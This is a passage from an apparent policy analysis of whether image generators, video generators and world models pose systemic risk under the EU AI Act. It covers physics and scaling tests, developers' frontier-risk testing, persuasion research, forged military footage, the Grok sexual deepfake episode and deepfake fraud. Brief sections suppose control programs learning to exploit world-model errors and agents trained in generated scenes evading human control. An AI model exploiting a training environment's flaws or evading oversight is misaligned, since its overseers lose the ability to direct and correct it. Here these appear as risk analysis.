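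Other results are similarly mixed. In Wiedemer and colleagues' study, Veo 3 drew the reflections on a rolling mirrored ball correctly every time. When a hand released an object over water, a rock behaved correctly in 83% of the model's clips and a bottle cap in 58%. Physics was Sora 2's best category in MME-CoF, with a score of 2.13 out of 4. Veo 3 scored 1.44 on the same prompts.

Here too, a language model may have rewritten the prompt. It could easily add that the cap floats and the rock sinks, leaving the generator only to draw the result. Such help is less likely when a test gives the generator an opening clip and no description. Even then, the generator may continue the clip correctly only because its training data contained many similar scenes. Researchers can reduce that problem by inventing situations with exact rules and checking whether the model still gets the outcome right.

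### Predicting the results of actions

World models need to predict outcomes correctly because other software relies on their predictions. In robotics, a developer can connect an action-conditioned video model to the program that controls a robot. The control program chooses an action, such as closing the gripper, and the video model generates the frames that the robot's camera would record next. The control program uses those frames as camera input to choose its next action. The developer can repeat this loop without a physical robot to train the program by rewarding runs that end with a cup on a shelf, or to test a finished program by counting how often it drops the cup. The control program can also try several actions in the video model and carry out the one with the best predicted result.

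For a software agent, key presses and clicks replace motor commands, and the frames show a game or a computer screen.

A world model's mistakes accumulate because it builds each prediction on earlier ones. If it has a 98% chance of being right at each step, and errors at different steps are independent, it will get through 50 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. A control program trained on the faulty runs may learn to exploit the model's errors, which don't exist in the real world.

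*Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how this kind of accuracy grows with compute. The researchers trained models with 20 million to one billion parameters from scratch. Each model received a picture of a solved 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube and a list of nine turns, and had to generate a video of the turns. The camera showed only three faces, so the model had to keep track of the colours of stickers that disappeared and later came back. The researchers had the correct answer for every frame from a simulator, and counted a frame as correct only if all 12 visible stickers had the right colour after a turn.

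The models learned to draw the cube long before they could show correctly how it changes when turned. One with 270 million parameters drew a convincing cube after 0.034 petaflop-days of training, but in the researchers' example it needed 17 times as much compute to get every visible colour right after four turns. The billion-parameter model got 0.3% of frames right at about 0.1 petaflop-days and 83.7% at 3.14 petaflop-days. The latter is still only about 1/37,000 of the EU's upper threshold.

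The loss was a poor guide to which model was better. After 1.5 million training videos, the billion-parameter model had a lower loss than one with 70 million parameters, but it got 3.67% of frames right, compared with 41% for the smaller model. Judging by its size, the larger model had also used roughly 14 times as much compute. For any single model, though, a lower loss generally meant better accuracy.

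Little of this result comes from a language model. The generator used a frozen text encoder, but the researchers added a new token for each possible turn, and the encoder's earlier training had not covered those tokens.

Guo, Wu and colleagues also trained transformers with about 2.8 million parameters to predict the sticker colours directly instead of drawing them. The better one was right 99.86% of the time after 20 turns and used less than a thousandth of the billion-parameter video model's compute. Most of the difficulty therefore came from learning the rules through pictures. This fits the argument that pixels are an inefficient way to teach abstract relationships, though a toy cube is much simpler than a kitchen or a factory.

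Neither the cube experiment nor the scaling laws for more realistic world models show how well a robot would perform after training in a video model. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) fits power laws to driving videos to predict the loss of a nine-billion-parameter model. These laws help a developer decide whether to spend more on data, model size or training, but they don't predict how many crashes a driving program would avoid after practising in the model.

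### Whether ten times the compute brings new abilities

If the company in the earlier example had ten times as much compute for its video generator, it could confidently expect a lower loss and would probably get better-looking clips, although the visible gains might be small if the model was already good. It could also reasonably hope for new visual abilities. In the cube experiment, about 30 times as much compute took the largest model from almost complete failure to getting most frames right. That is a new ability in practice, and someone judging the clips only by their realism could easily have missed it. Veo 3's improvement over Veo 2 on mazes may be another example, if compute was the main cause.

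There is no similar evidence that a larger generator would learn mathematics, programming or chemistry from ordinary video. Wan 2.5's results without its rewriter suggest that it had learned almost no mathematics, at least none that users could elicit with a prompt. A developer could change this through the training data. Tong and colleagues propose turning large collections of text into videos of handwriting, so that a generator learns to write one word after another. A model trained this way might well gain a language model's abilities, but it would have learned them from text, using much more compute per word.

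Compute therefore indicates reasonably well how a given design will improve, but it is a poor guide to which of two designs can do more. Training methods can matter as much as scale. Guo, Wu and colleagues raised the accuracy of their smallest video model from 31.1% to 67.3%, using the same number of training videos, by also training it to predict the cube's state and feeding those predictions back to it. When they gave a 120-million-parameter model 60% more videos, its accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

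The same experiment shows a weakness in the scaling analyses that a company might submit to the Commission before training. A company that stopped training the billion-parameter model at 0.1 petaflop-days would have seen 0.3% accuracy and could have concluded in good faith that the design was unable to track hidden objects.

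## Whether image and video generators could contribute to a catastrophe

A company whose model carries systemic risk can show that it meets its duties by following the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code. Signatories must assess four risks for every such model, whether it writes text or makes pictures:

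- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm, where a model makes an attack or accident much easier to cause or much worse;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, where a model enables large and sophisticated attacks on computer systems;
- harmful manipulation, where someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people making high-stakes decisions.

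The European Commission also lists 14 capabilities that could cause systemic risk. A model that only makes video clearly has one of them, the ability to process several types of data. It arguably partly has two others, the ability to deceive people and the ability to seriously infringe their fundamental rights. It can't plan far ahead, use tools or copy itself.

Sexual deepfakes are not among the four risks, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. An appendix to the chapter gives examples for signatories to draw on, such as child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. A signatory then has to decide whether each risk meets the Act's definition of systemic risk. It could conclude that sexual deepfakes do not, because much smaller generators make them just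 as well, and leave them out of its full assessment.

Civil-society groups criticised this approach while the Code was a draft. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the main list left out discrimination and privacy, although the Act gives both as examples of systemic risk. An article in Tech Policy Press complained that the draft listed sexual imagery as an optional risk. In the final text, signatories must consider these examples, but only the original four risks are compulsory.

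### Weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control

To help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, a model needs accurate technical knowledge and a way to convey it. Pictures can convey such knowledge, and a labelled diagram may be clearer than a page of text, so a model isn't safe in this respect merely because it produces no text.

The best evidence comes from OpenAI's *System Card* (2026), a report on its safety tests of ChatGPT Images 2.0, an image generator released in April. OpenAI prompted the model for images, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances, and asked a bioweapons expert to judge the results. In a few cases, the expert thought the images were accurate enough to possibly help. OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards it uses for models with "High" capability in biology, meaning models that could give novices meaningful help creating known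 threats.

OpenAI did not report which part of the service supplied the knowledge. In "thinking" mode, the service can search the web and use a reasoning model to plan the picture. If the reasoning model supplied the knowledge, the main danger is that users could get dangerous information in a picture when a filter would have blocked the same information as text. OpenAI addressed this danger by writing a version of its biological safety policy for images.

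According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the company tested the successor in September by giving it questions designed for language models and telling it to draw a picture containing its reasoning and a final answer. OpenAI graded only the answer. Neither version of the model reached the High level in biology or cybersecurity, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution. The method could underestimate a model that reaches the right answer but draws it illegibly. It also measures knowledge, whereas the expert in April had judged the usefulness of a diagram.

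*Veo*, Google's technical report on Veo 3, describes the most detailed tests of a video generator. Google checked whether the model could make instructive videos about nuclear and radiological materials, explosives and missiles. It found that Veo 3 could not meaningfully help someone cause harm, because it modeled the physics poorly and consistently depicted the equipment incorrectly. The report describes no results for chemical and biological weapons, although the section's heading includes them.

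A model that contributes to cyber offence has to find weaknesses in software and write programs that exploit them. In April, OpenAI set this risk aside because image models can't create and execute code in a way that would scale attacks. But a picture can contain code that other software can read, so OpenAI was sensible to start testing for cyber capability in September. Google tested whether Veo 3 could make tutorials on basic cybersecurity skills and found little evidence of risk, partly because the model wrote text badly. Poor text is no longer a good reason for reassurance, since OpenAI advertises dense text as a strength of Images 2.0. A video generator is more likely to help an attacker impersonate a colleague and trick someone into granting access, though a person or another program would still have to carry out the attack.

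Loss of control requires a model that can act on its own, pursue a plan and evade human oversight, whereas a video generator stops once it has made a clip. Google tested whether Veo 3 could help an AI system replicate itself, for example by making viral videos to raise money, but again found little evidence of risk. In September 2026, OpenAI set aside the risk of AI self-improvement because image models can't write and run code as self-improvement would require. This reasoning is convincing for a standalone generator, but less so for one connected to a reasoning model with tools. The Code requires signatories to consider the software into which others may foreseeably integrate their model.

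### What developers tested and what they inferred

In its *Sora System Card* (2024), OpenAI identified persuasion as the main possible frontier risk of video generation, through impersonation, misinformation and social engineering. It reported no evidence of significant risk from cyber-attacks, CBRN weapons or autonomy, since these depend on scientific knowledge, interaction with computers or independent decisions, which are beyond a video tool's capabilities.

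Four months later, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and impossible to realise in the same way with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or irremediable. OpenAI chose to address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

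Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider societal and regulatory issue. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's reasons unconvincing and recalled that the framework had previously defined "Critical" persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interests. No experiment with video has come close to that level, but a less persuasive model could still do serious harm.

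OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) has no section on frontier risks. It lists political persuasion only as a type of content to block, alongside violence and nudity. OpenAI's filters stopped 95.5% of test videos that broke its rules on political persuasion. If each attempt had the same independent chance of getting through, someone who tried 15 times would have about an even chance of getting at least one video through, unless OpenAI suspended the account first. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does have a heading for harmful manipulation.

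Google's framework for severe risks includes harmful manipulation, but to assess its image models the company has mostly relied on tests of related models. The *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) cites the results for Gemini 3 Pro, the model on which Google built the image version. In the *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026), Google reasons that the model should perform similarly to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached none of the critical levels. The *Veo 3.1 Lite Model Card* (2026), for a video model, refers readers to the Veo 3 card and adds only that safety had not declined since Veo 3.1. The *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes safety testing in general terms and gives no results for frontier risks.

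| Model | Frontier risks with reported tests | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sora (December 2024) | None | Possible risk from persuasion; no evidence of significant risk elsewhere |
| Veo 3 (May 2025) | Self-replication, tool use, cyber, CBRN and explosives | Little evidence of risk |
| Sora 2 (September 2025) | None | None reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image (November 2025) | Those tested in Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro reached no critical level |
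| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (February 2026) | Those tested in Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unlikely to reach a critical level |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) | Biology | Safeguards as if High in biology |
| Gemini Omni Flash (May 2026) | None | None reported |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 (September 2026) | Biology and cyber | Below High in both |

Google's inference from one model to another is reasonable for weapons and cyber-attacks, because if a language model lacks dangerous knowledge, a version that also generates images is unlikely to have learned it from pictures. The inference is much weaker for manipulation, because realistic images give the new model a way to deceive people that a text model doesn't have. The Code allows a similar shortcut when a new model is at least as safe as a reference model, but only if the company foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise. Generating convincing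 photographs of events that never happened seems to be a materially different way.

Making deepfakes was the only capability that stood out in Google's tests of Veo 3. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) describes the results as lower in quality than those from dedicated deepfake tools, and the technical report adds that users had much less control over them, particularly over speech. A year later, Gemini Omni Flash could change what people say in existing footage, but Google held that feature back while it worked out how to release it safely. OpenAI warned with both of its 2026 image models that greater realism could make deepfakes more convincing.

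None of these reports measures how much a generator changes what viewers believe or do. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a taskforce meeting where companies that signed the Code discussed how to identify scenarios for harmful manipulation, so how to test for it may still be unsettled. The best evidence of effects on viewers comes from academic experiments.

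### Whether video persuades better than text

Video could convince people that something happened, or it could change their opinions and behaviour. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues tested both effects in *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text* (2021), using 72 political clips and 7,609 American participants. For each message, they randomly assigned participants to watch the video, read a detailed transcript or receive no message.

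Participants were more likely to believe that an event had happened if they watched the video than if they read the transcript. The effect on attitudes and intended behaviour was much smaller. The difference between video and transcript was about as large as the difference between transcript and nothing, or smaller. Political messages seldom change many minds, so the extra effect of video was also small in absolute terms.

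Those clips were genuine campaign and advocacy material. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2021) reports experiments on fabricated ones with 5,750 Americans. Some participants saw a deepfake of a politician in an invented scandal, while others got the same story as a headline or an audio recording. Up to half of those who saw the deepfake believed it, but the headline and the recording were about as convincing.

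The two studies differ on whether video is more believable than text, perhaps because a headline from an apparent news outlet has an authority that a transcript lacks. Today's forgeries are also more realistic than those Barari and colleagues used, so a new experiment might find an advantage for video. But both studies suggest that whether people accept a false story depends less on the medium than on other factors, such as who tells it and whether it fits what they already think.

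Conversational AI systems have produced stronger results. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Debating and canvassing depend on answering the other person's objections, which a finished video can't do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK. It found that the models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and that the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

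These experiments did not compare a chatbot with a video of the same argument, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain. The results are consistent with the Code's definition of harmful manipulation, which gives particular weight to exchanges over several turns. A company could use a video generator to give a persuasive language model a realistic face and voice. The language model would choose the arguments and adapt them to the listener, while the face and voice might increase the listener's trust or attention. It is not known whether they would add much, but developers could test this fairly easily.

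### Forged footage in elections

A forged clip could decide a close election even if it changed only a small share of votes. If five million voters saw it and it changed the vote of one in 500, that would be 10,000 votes. But the clip would have to reach undecided voters and persuade them despite denials and everything else they see during the campaign.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined known uses of AI in elections around the world that year. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases, such as when campaigns used AI to translate speeches. For the deceptive cases, they argued that someone could have made similar content cheaply without AI, with an actor or ordinary editing software.

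Video generators have improved a great deal since 2024, and a list of known cases leaves out forgeries that nobody noticed. Such a list also can't show how many votes a forgery changed. In Slovakia in 2023, a forged audio recording spread two days before the election, in which the opposition politician Michal Šimečka appeared to discuss how to rig the vote. His party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording caused the loss.

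A forgery that changed an election result could well count as a systemic risk under the Act, because the definition covers harm to society as a whole. It would lead to a catastrophe in the narrower sense only if the new government made decisions that caused mass casualties, and those decisions would have many other causes.

### How a forged video could escalate a military crisis

The Code's definition of manipulation also covers deceiving a few people who make high-stakes decisions. This offers a shorter route from a video to mass casualties, because a national leader could order a military response to an event that never happened. The argument has four premises:

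1. A generator can produce footage of an attack, an order or an atrocity that looks real for at least a few hours.
2. During a crisis, the footage reaches national leaders or a public that can put pressure on them.
3. Leaders act on it before other evidence shows that it is false, or despite such evidence.
4. The other side retaliates, and the fighting escalates until it causes mass casualties.

Video generators can probably now make fake footage of an attack that many people would believe. In 2025, Google tested whether Veo 3 could make footage of missile, explosive and radiological attacks that might circulate as real and cause panic. The model drew launches and explosions inaccurately, and its frequent camera cuts made the clips look like scenes from a film. Newer models are more realistic, and footage doesn't have to be perfect to fool people. A short, shaky clip on a phone hides many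 errors, and people have repeatedly passed off scenes from the video game *Arma 3* as real combat.

There is good evidence for the second premise. In March 2022, hackers broke into a Ukrainian news site and posted a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. In June 2023, hacked radio and television stations in Russian border regions broadcast a fake address in which Vladimir Putin declared martial law. In May 2025, during fighting between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, a deepfake showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft, and several Indian news outlets reported it as genuine.

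None of these forgeries is known to have caused a military response, and the third premise is the weakest. Zelensky denied the surrender almost at once. When a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread in May 2023, share prices dipped briefly, but the local fire department soon confirmed that nothing had happened. Officials can also check a video of a missile launch against sources that the public lacks, such as radar, satellites, reports from their own forces and direct lines to other governments.

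These checks have worked even against false evidence that officials would trust far more than a clip on social media. In November 1979, computers at NORAD, the US and Canadian air defence command, displayed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded data from a training exercise. The military began to prepare a response, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of missiles.

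However, officials don't always check a report before responding to it. In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded on Twitter to a fabricated text article claiming that Israel had threatened a nuclear attack, and reminded Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. The Israeli defence ministry replied that the article was false, and the exchange did not escalate. This is the closest known case to the scenario.

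Verification is harder in two situations. If a video appears to show soldiers killing civilians in a remote village, radar can't disprove it, and public anger may build before investigators arrive. And if an attacker has also disrupted communications, leaders may be unable to reach the people who could tell them the truth. But leaders usually have days to respond to a reported atrocity. They may have less than half an hour to respond to a long-range missile attack, but governments have specialised sensors to detect one. A forged video would be most dangerous in a crisis with great time pressure and few independent sources, for instance between neighbouring states whose forces were already fighting.

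The fourth premise depends almost entirely on such conditions. A forgery is unlikely to start a war between two calm governments, but it might change a decision in an already severe crisis. It would then be one cause among many, as rumours and mistaken reports have been in the past. The probability in any particular crisis seems low, but the possible harm is large enough to deserve some attention.

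Even if all four premises are true, the largest video generators need special rules only if more training compute also makes escalation materially more likely. The 2016 case needed no generator, and the forgeries of 2022 and 2023 came before the best video generators. A larger model could help a forger by making longer footage, or consistent views of the same event from several cameras, which would look like independent confirmation to journalists. But a government planning such an operation could also hire actors and visual-effects artists, so a large generator would matter most to smaller groups that couldn't afford them.

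### Distrust of real footage

Forgeries could also do harm without deceiving anyone. If people know that any video might be fake, they may stop believing real ones, and a politician caught on camera can claim the recording is a forgery. Researchers call the benefit to the politician the "liar's dividend". The fear is that courts, journalists and voters would gradually lose a shared way to establish what happened.

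Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, found some support for the fear that deepfakes reduce trust in news on social media. They showed 2,005 people in the UK versions of a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama. Only about 15% of those who saw a deceptive version believed it, but more than a third weren't sure whether it was real. Those who felt uncertain also had less trust in news on social media. Because participants watched only once, the study can't show whether such distrust lasts, and greater scepticism of social media isn't necessarily harmful.

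*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians can regain support by dismissing real scandals as misinformation, using five experiments on more than 15,000 Americans. Participants read about a real political scandal or saw a video of it, and some then received a statement in which the politician made this claim. The claim won back some support among those who had read about the scandal, but it was largely ineffective among those who had seen a video. It also didn't reduce general trust in the media. The experiments took place before realistic video generators were widely available, so politicians may find it easier to dismiss a video today.

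General distrust would be a large-scale harm, perhaps hard to reverse, and the Act's words "society as a whole" could cover it. It would meet this reference's definition of catastrophic risk only if it led to something worse, for example by preventing a government from convincing people that an epidemic was real. It also fits OpenAI's criteria poorly, because the harm would be gradual and difficult to measure.

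Leaders who expect forgeries are less likely to act on a fake video in a military crisis, which weakens the argument that such a video could cause escalation. But they may also dismiss genuine footage of an attack or a massacre, and a government that committed one could more easily deny it.

Training compute probably has little effect on this kind of distrust. People become suspicious because they know that convincing forgeries exist, and models well below 10^25 FLOP already make them. Once ordinary viewers can't tell real clips from generated ones, a larger model can't make the problem much worse for them, although it might still deceive forensic experts. OpenAI and Google add hidden watermarks to generated content, but this helps only if most developers do the same, and a clip without a watermark may still be generated.

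### World models and more capable agents

World models could contribute to a catastrophe even if their output deceives no one, because AI agents can train in scenes that the models generate. An agent trained this way might acquire capabilities that a video generator lacks, including long-term planning and the control of physical systems, both of which the Code lists.

Loss of control would also require that the skills learned in generated scenes work in the real world, that the resulting agent be able to resist or evade human control, and that its developer give it enough access to cause large-scale harm. Experiments so far mostly concern the first condition, and the evidence for it is limited, as the errors of models trained on a simple toy cube showed. Practice with moving objects is also more likely to produce a dexterous robot than an agent that can hack computers or outwit its supervisors,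 abilities that are currently much stronger in language models.

Google tested a version of this route by checking whether Veo 3 could produce training data for harmful robots. It found little evidence of risk, but Veo 3 is a general video generator. A dedicated world model, which is designed to respond to a robot's actions, would be a better model to test.

The Commission's counting rules for private synthetic data and existing weights capture part of this contribution, provided the agent is a general-purpose model. But when a company only sells access to a world model, its customers may train agents it never sees. The company can test how accurately the world model predicts the results of actions, but someone has to test the agent itself to find out whether it has become dangerous.

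## Sexual deepfakes and fraud, and the compute behind them

People have used image generators to make sexual pictures of a great many women and children without their consent, though these models have not contributed to any known catastrophe. The evidence points mainly to open models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP and to one chatbot with a very large audience, which suggests that training compute is a poor guide to this harm.

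### The Grok images of January 2026

Users of Elon Musk's social network X can give instructions there to Grok, a chatbot from his company xAI. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that a flood of sexual images began on 31 December 2025, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users told the chatbot to undress women and children in real photographs, and X did not restrict the feature until 8 January.

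According to The Decoder, the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit watchdog, estimated that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 200,000 a day. The News International's *EU to extend investigation into Grok, X recommenders' systems under DSA* (2026) gives a higher CCDH estimate of three million, which includes children. The totals may differ because the lower one covers only women, or because the counters defined "sexualised" differently. The CCDH also estimated that about 65% of Grok's images were sexualised. If that share and the three million describe the same set of images, Grok made about 4.6 million images in all.

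*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a CCDH figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The European Commission more cautiously describes content that "may amount to" such material.

These figures are counts of pictures, not victims, so ten thousand pictures could show ten thousand people or a few hundred. Unlike these figures, the counts from hotlines such as the UK's Internet Watch Foundation include only images that an analyst has looked at. Hotline counts are more certain, but they cover only what the public reported or the staff found, so they can rise because the staff searched harder.

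In January, the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *EU orders X to preserve all Grok-related documents through 2026*. On 26 January, it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being, and whether X sent it a risk report on Grok's functions before releasing them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened its own inquiry into X, as The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images* reports.

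The Commission's investigation was apparently still open in early December 2026. Vergnolle, who has studied X's three annual risk reports, writes that none mentions Grok and that one classifies the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it in the reports. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. X's €120 million fine in December 2025 was for other breaches of the DSA.

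### Variants of open models

People can also make such pictures with open models, whose developers have published the parameters. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 variants of these models, each adapted to depict a particular real person. Most were on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. Users had downloaded the variants nearly 15 million times since the site's launch in November 2022, an average of about 430 times each.

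The researchers analysed in detail more than 2,000 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two families of open image models. Of these variants, 96% targeted women, ranging from celebrities to Instagram users with few followers. The information attached to many variants suggested that their makers intended them for sexual images, although the hosting sites' terms ostensibly prohibit that.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of abuse, since one person may never use a variant and another may make thousands of pictures with it. Hawkins and colleagues think their results probably capture only a fraction of the problem. Privately shared variants would be especially hard to find.

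Nudify services are websites and apps that turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators* describes three of the most widely used, all run by one UK-based company. The services had featured in cases involving Australian students, and they received about 100,000 visits a month from Australia until the company blocked users there in response to action by the country's online safety regulator. EUobserver's *What is Europe doing about deepfake porn?* reports that teenagers in Spain used free software to make nude images of girls they knew, and that members of closed chat groups at South Korean schools and universities exchanged such images on a mass scale.

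The Journal repeats the European Parliament's widely quoted figures that up to 95% of online deepfakes are non-consensual pornography and that 99% of deepfake pornography targets women. The first figure is less informative because it depends heavily on where researchers searched. A search of pornographic sites would give a much higher share than a search of political posts. The second figure is close to what Hawkins and colleagues found.

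### The compute these images required

Training the image diffusion model in the Commission's annex took about 1% of the upper compute threshold. Stable Diffusion and Flux each include several models, and the larger ones may have taken considerably more compute to train.

Even so, an open image model would need a very large amount of training to reach 10^25 FLOP. At the compression in the earlier examples, an image of 1024 × 1024 pixels becomes 4,096 latent tokens. For a model with 12 billion parameters, the 6PD formula then gives about 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per image, so the developer would have to show the model about 34 billion images, counting repeats, to reach the threshold. Including the compute used for attention would lower that number somewhat. Meta showed Movie Gen 1.94 billion images during training, plus video clips.

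Adapting a base model to depict one person adds almost no compute. If each of the 35,000 variants had taken an hour on one H100 chip at 40% of its peak speed, together they would have used about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.5% of the upper threshold. Under the Commission's one-third rule, modifications this small would not normally make anyone the provider of a general-purpose model.

Grok may be different, because xAI trains very large language models. No training compute figure for its image generator appears to be public, and if one model handles both language and images, most of the compute may have gone into text. But the timing suggests that compute did not set off the episode. The generator's training compute was presumably about the same the week before Musk's post and the week after, while more people knew about the feature and wanted to use it after the post. X responded by restricting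 access.

### Whether harm tracks compute

Records of past abuse don't rule out that larger generators are more dangerous than small ones, because the records reflect what developers allow as well as what models can do. Most of the largest generators come from companies that filter prompts and outputs. If Google's and OpenAI's models appear in few cases of abuse, the filters may be the reason, and the same models without filters might do more harm than any small model has done.

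The Grok episode comes closest to showing what happens when a large company releases a generator with weak safeguards to a huge audience. The number of images was enormous, but a much smaller generator in the same position might have produced almost as many. It helps to split the total harm into four parts:

Harm = N × a × s × d

N is the number of people who can use the generator, a is how often each of them tries to make an abusive image, s is the share of attempts that succeed, and d is the average damage a successful image does. More training compute can raise s and d, but it has less effect on s once a model succeeds most of the time. If a small model without filters succeeds in 80% of attempts, a perfect one would raise the total damage by only a quarter, while offering the small model to ten times as many people with the same habits would raise it tenfold. Filters lower s whatever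 the model's size.

Extra compute could have more effect through d. A large video model can add movement, speech and greater length, and a video with a victim's voice might well be more distressing than a still picture. It might also convince an employer or relative who would have doubted a crude forgery. But sexual deepfakes harm people even when nobody believes they are real. Many who saw the Grok images presumably knew that a chatbot had made them, but that did little to lessen the harm to the women shown.

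A larger model also doesn't necessarily make better deepfakes, because a small model built for one task can outperform a much larger one at it. Google judged Veo 3's deepfakes worse than those from dedicated tools.

Large models may matter most because they are easy to use. A chatbot that understands ordinary language removes the need for technical skill, which probably increases both N and a. But nudify services also remove that need, with a simple website, so ease of use isn't unique to large models.

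A platform's reach can multiply the harm from a few images. EUobserver reports that sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift were viewed around 50 million times before X removed them. Whichever model made them, the same images would have done far less harm if they had stayed on one person's computer.

On this evidence, compute matters mainly until a generator can produce a recognisable likeness, and open models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP can already do that. Beyond that point, availability, safeguards and reach seem to matter more. The evidence is much stronger for still images than for video, because Hawkins and colleagues studied image models and the Grok counts cover images.

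### Deepfake fraud

Quality matters more in fraud than in sexual deepfakes because the forgery has to deceive someone. A criminal might imitate a company director to persuade an employee to transfer money, or imitate a celebrity to advertise a worthless investment.

Losses from deepfake fraud are harder to count than sexual deepfakes. A bank knows that a customer sent money to a criminal, but it usually can't tell whether the face or voice that persuaded the customer was real, and the customer may not know either. A firm that fell for an ordinary email might also claim it was fooled by a sophisticated deepfake because that is less embarrassing. Companies that sell detection software benefit from high estimates, so figures from police, courts or regulators deserve more weight. Even those are reliable only if investigators have examined a recording or found other evidence that the criminal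 used AI.

A larger generator would help more with recorded fraud than with live impersonation. On a live video call at 24 frames a second, the software has about 42 milliseconds for each frame. Larger models generally need more arithmetic per frame, so small, fast models are better suited to live impersonation. Some of these may be distilled from a large model, whose compute then contributed indirectly, even if the counting rules exclude it. A recorded message has no such time limit, and a large generator could make it longer and more convincing.

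The video is also only one part of the deception. The criminal needs to know whom the employee trusts and what kind of payment would seem normal, and a video generator doesn't provide that information. The success of fake advertisements depends heavily on whether the platform checks who is paying for them. Platforms can expose users to scams even when no generator is involved. The Commission fined X in December 2025 partly over paid verification badges, which, according to Nairametrics, misled users and increased their exposure to scams.

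### Whether such harm is "systemic" under the AI Act

The Commission already treats sexual deepfakes as a possible systemic risk under the DSA. That law applies the concept of systemic risk to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and X had 112 million when the Commission designated it. The AI Act uses the same term, but its definition also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. The Grok images could therefore be evidence of a systemic risk for X as a platform but not for xAI as a model provider.

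The rest of the Act's definition fits these harms fairly well. They affect fundamental rights such as dignity and privacy, can spread quickly, and may have a very large number of victims. EUobserver also reports that perpetrators use sexual deepfakes to drive women out of public life, and that thousands of young women in South Korea deleted their social media accounts out of fear. If that happened widely enough, it would harm society as well as the people in the pictures.

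The main obstacle is the word "specific", because much smaller models create the same risk. A lawyer could propose a looser reading, under which a risk qualifies if advanced capabilities make it materially worse. The Commission's examples support this reading, since they include discrimination and disinformation, and small models can contribute to both. But if any material contribution were enough, "specific" would exclude very little.

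Even under the looser reading, the 10^25 FLOP threshold wouldn't be a good way to find the models behind most recorded abuse. It would miss the base models of the 35,000 variants, unless the Commission designated them individually. Designation would also come too late to control the copies people have already downloaded.

The duties above the threshold could do more good when applied to a chatbot such as Grok. If its provider had to test the image function for risks to fundamental rights and report serious incidents, the provider might find a weakness before millions of people did. But the model would probably exceed the threshold because of its language training, which is largely unrelated to the risks of its image function.

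### Marks and labels

Article 50 of the Act requires providers of AI systems to mark generated content, and deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to disclose deepfakes. It applies regardless of training compute. The Brussels Times' *New EU rules seek to expose AI interactions from August 2026* describes a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission expected in June 2026, that would help companies show that they comply. An amendment in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows the Commission to set common rules itself if it finds such a code inadequate. The Commission adopted its final guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July, according to Mondaq.

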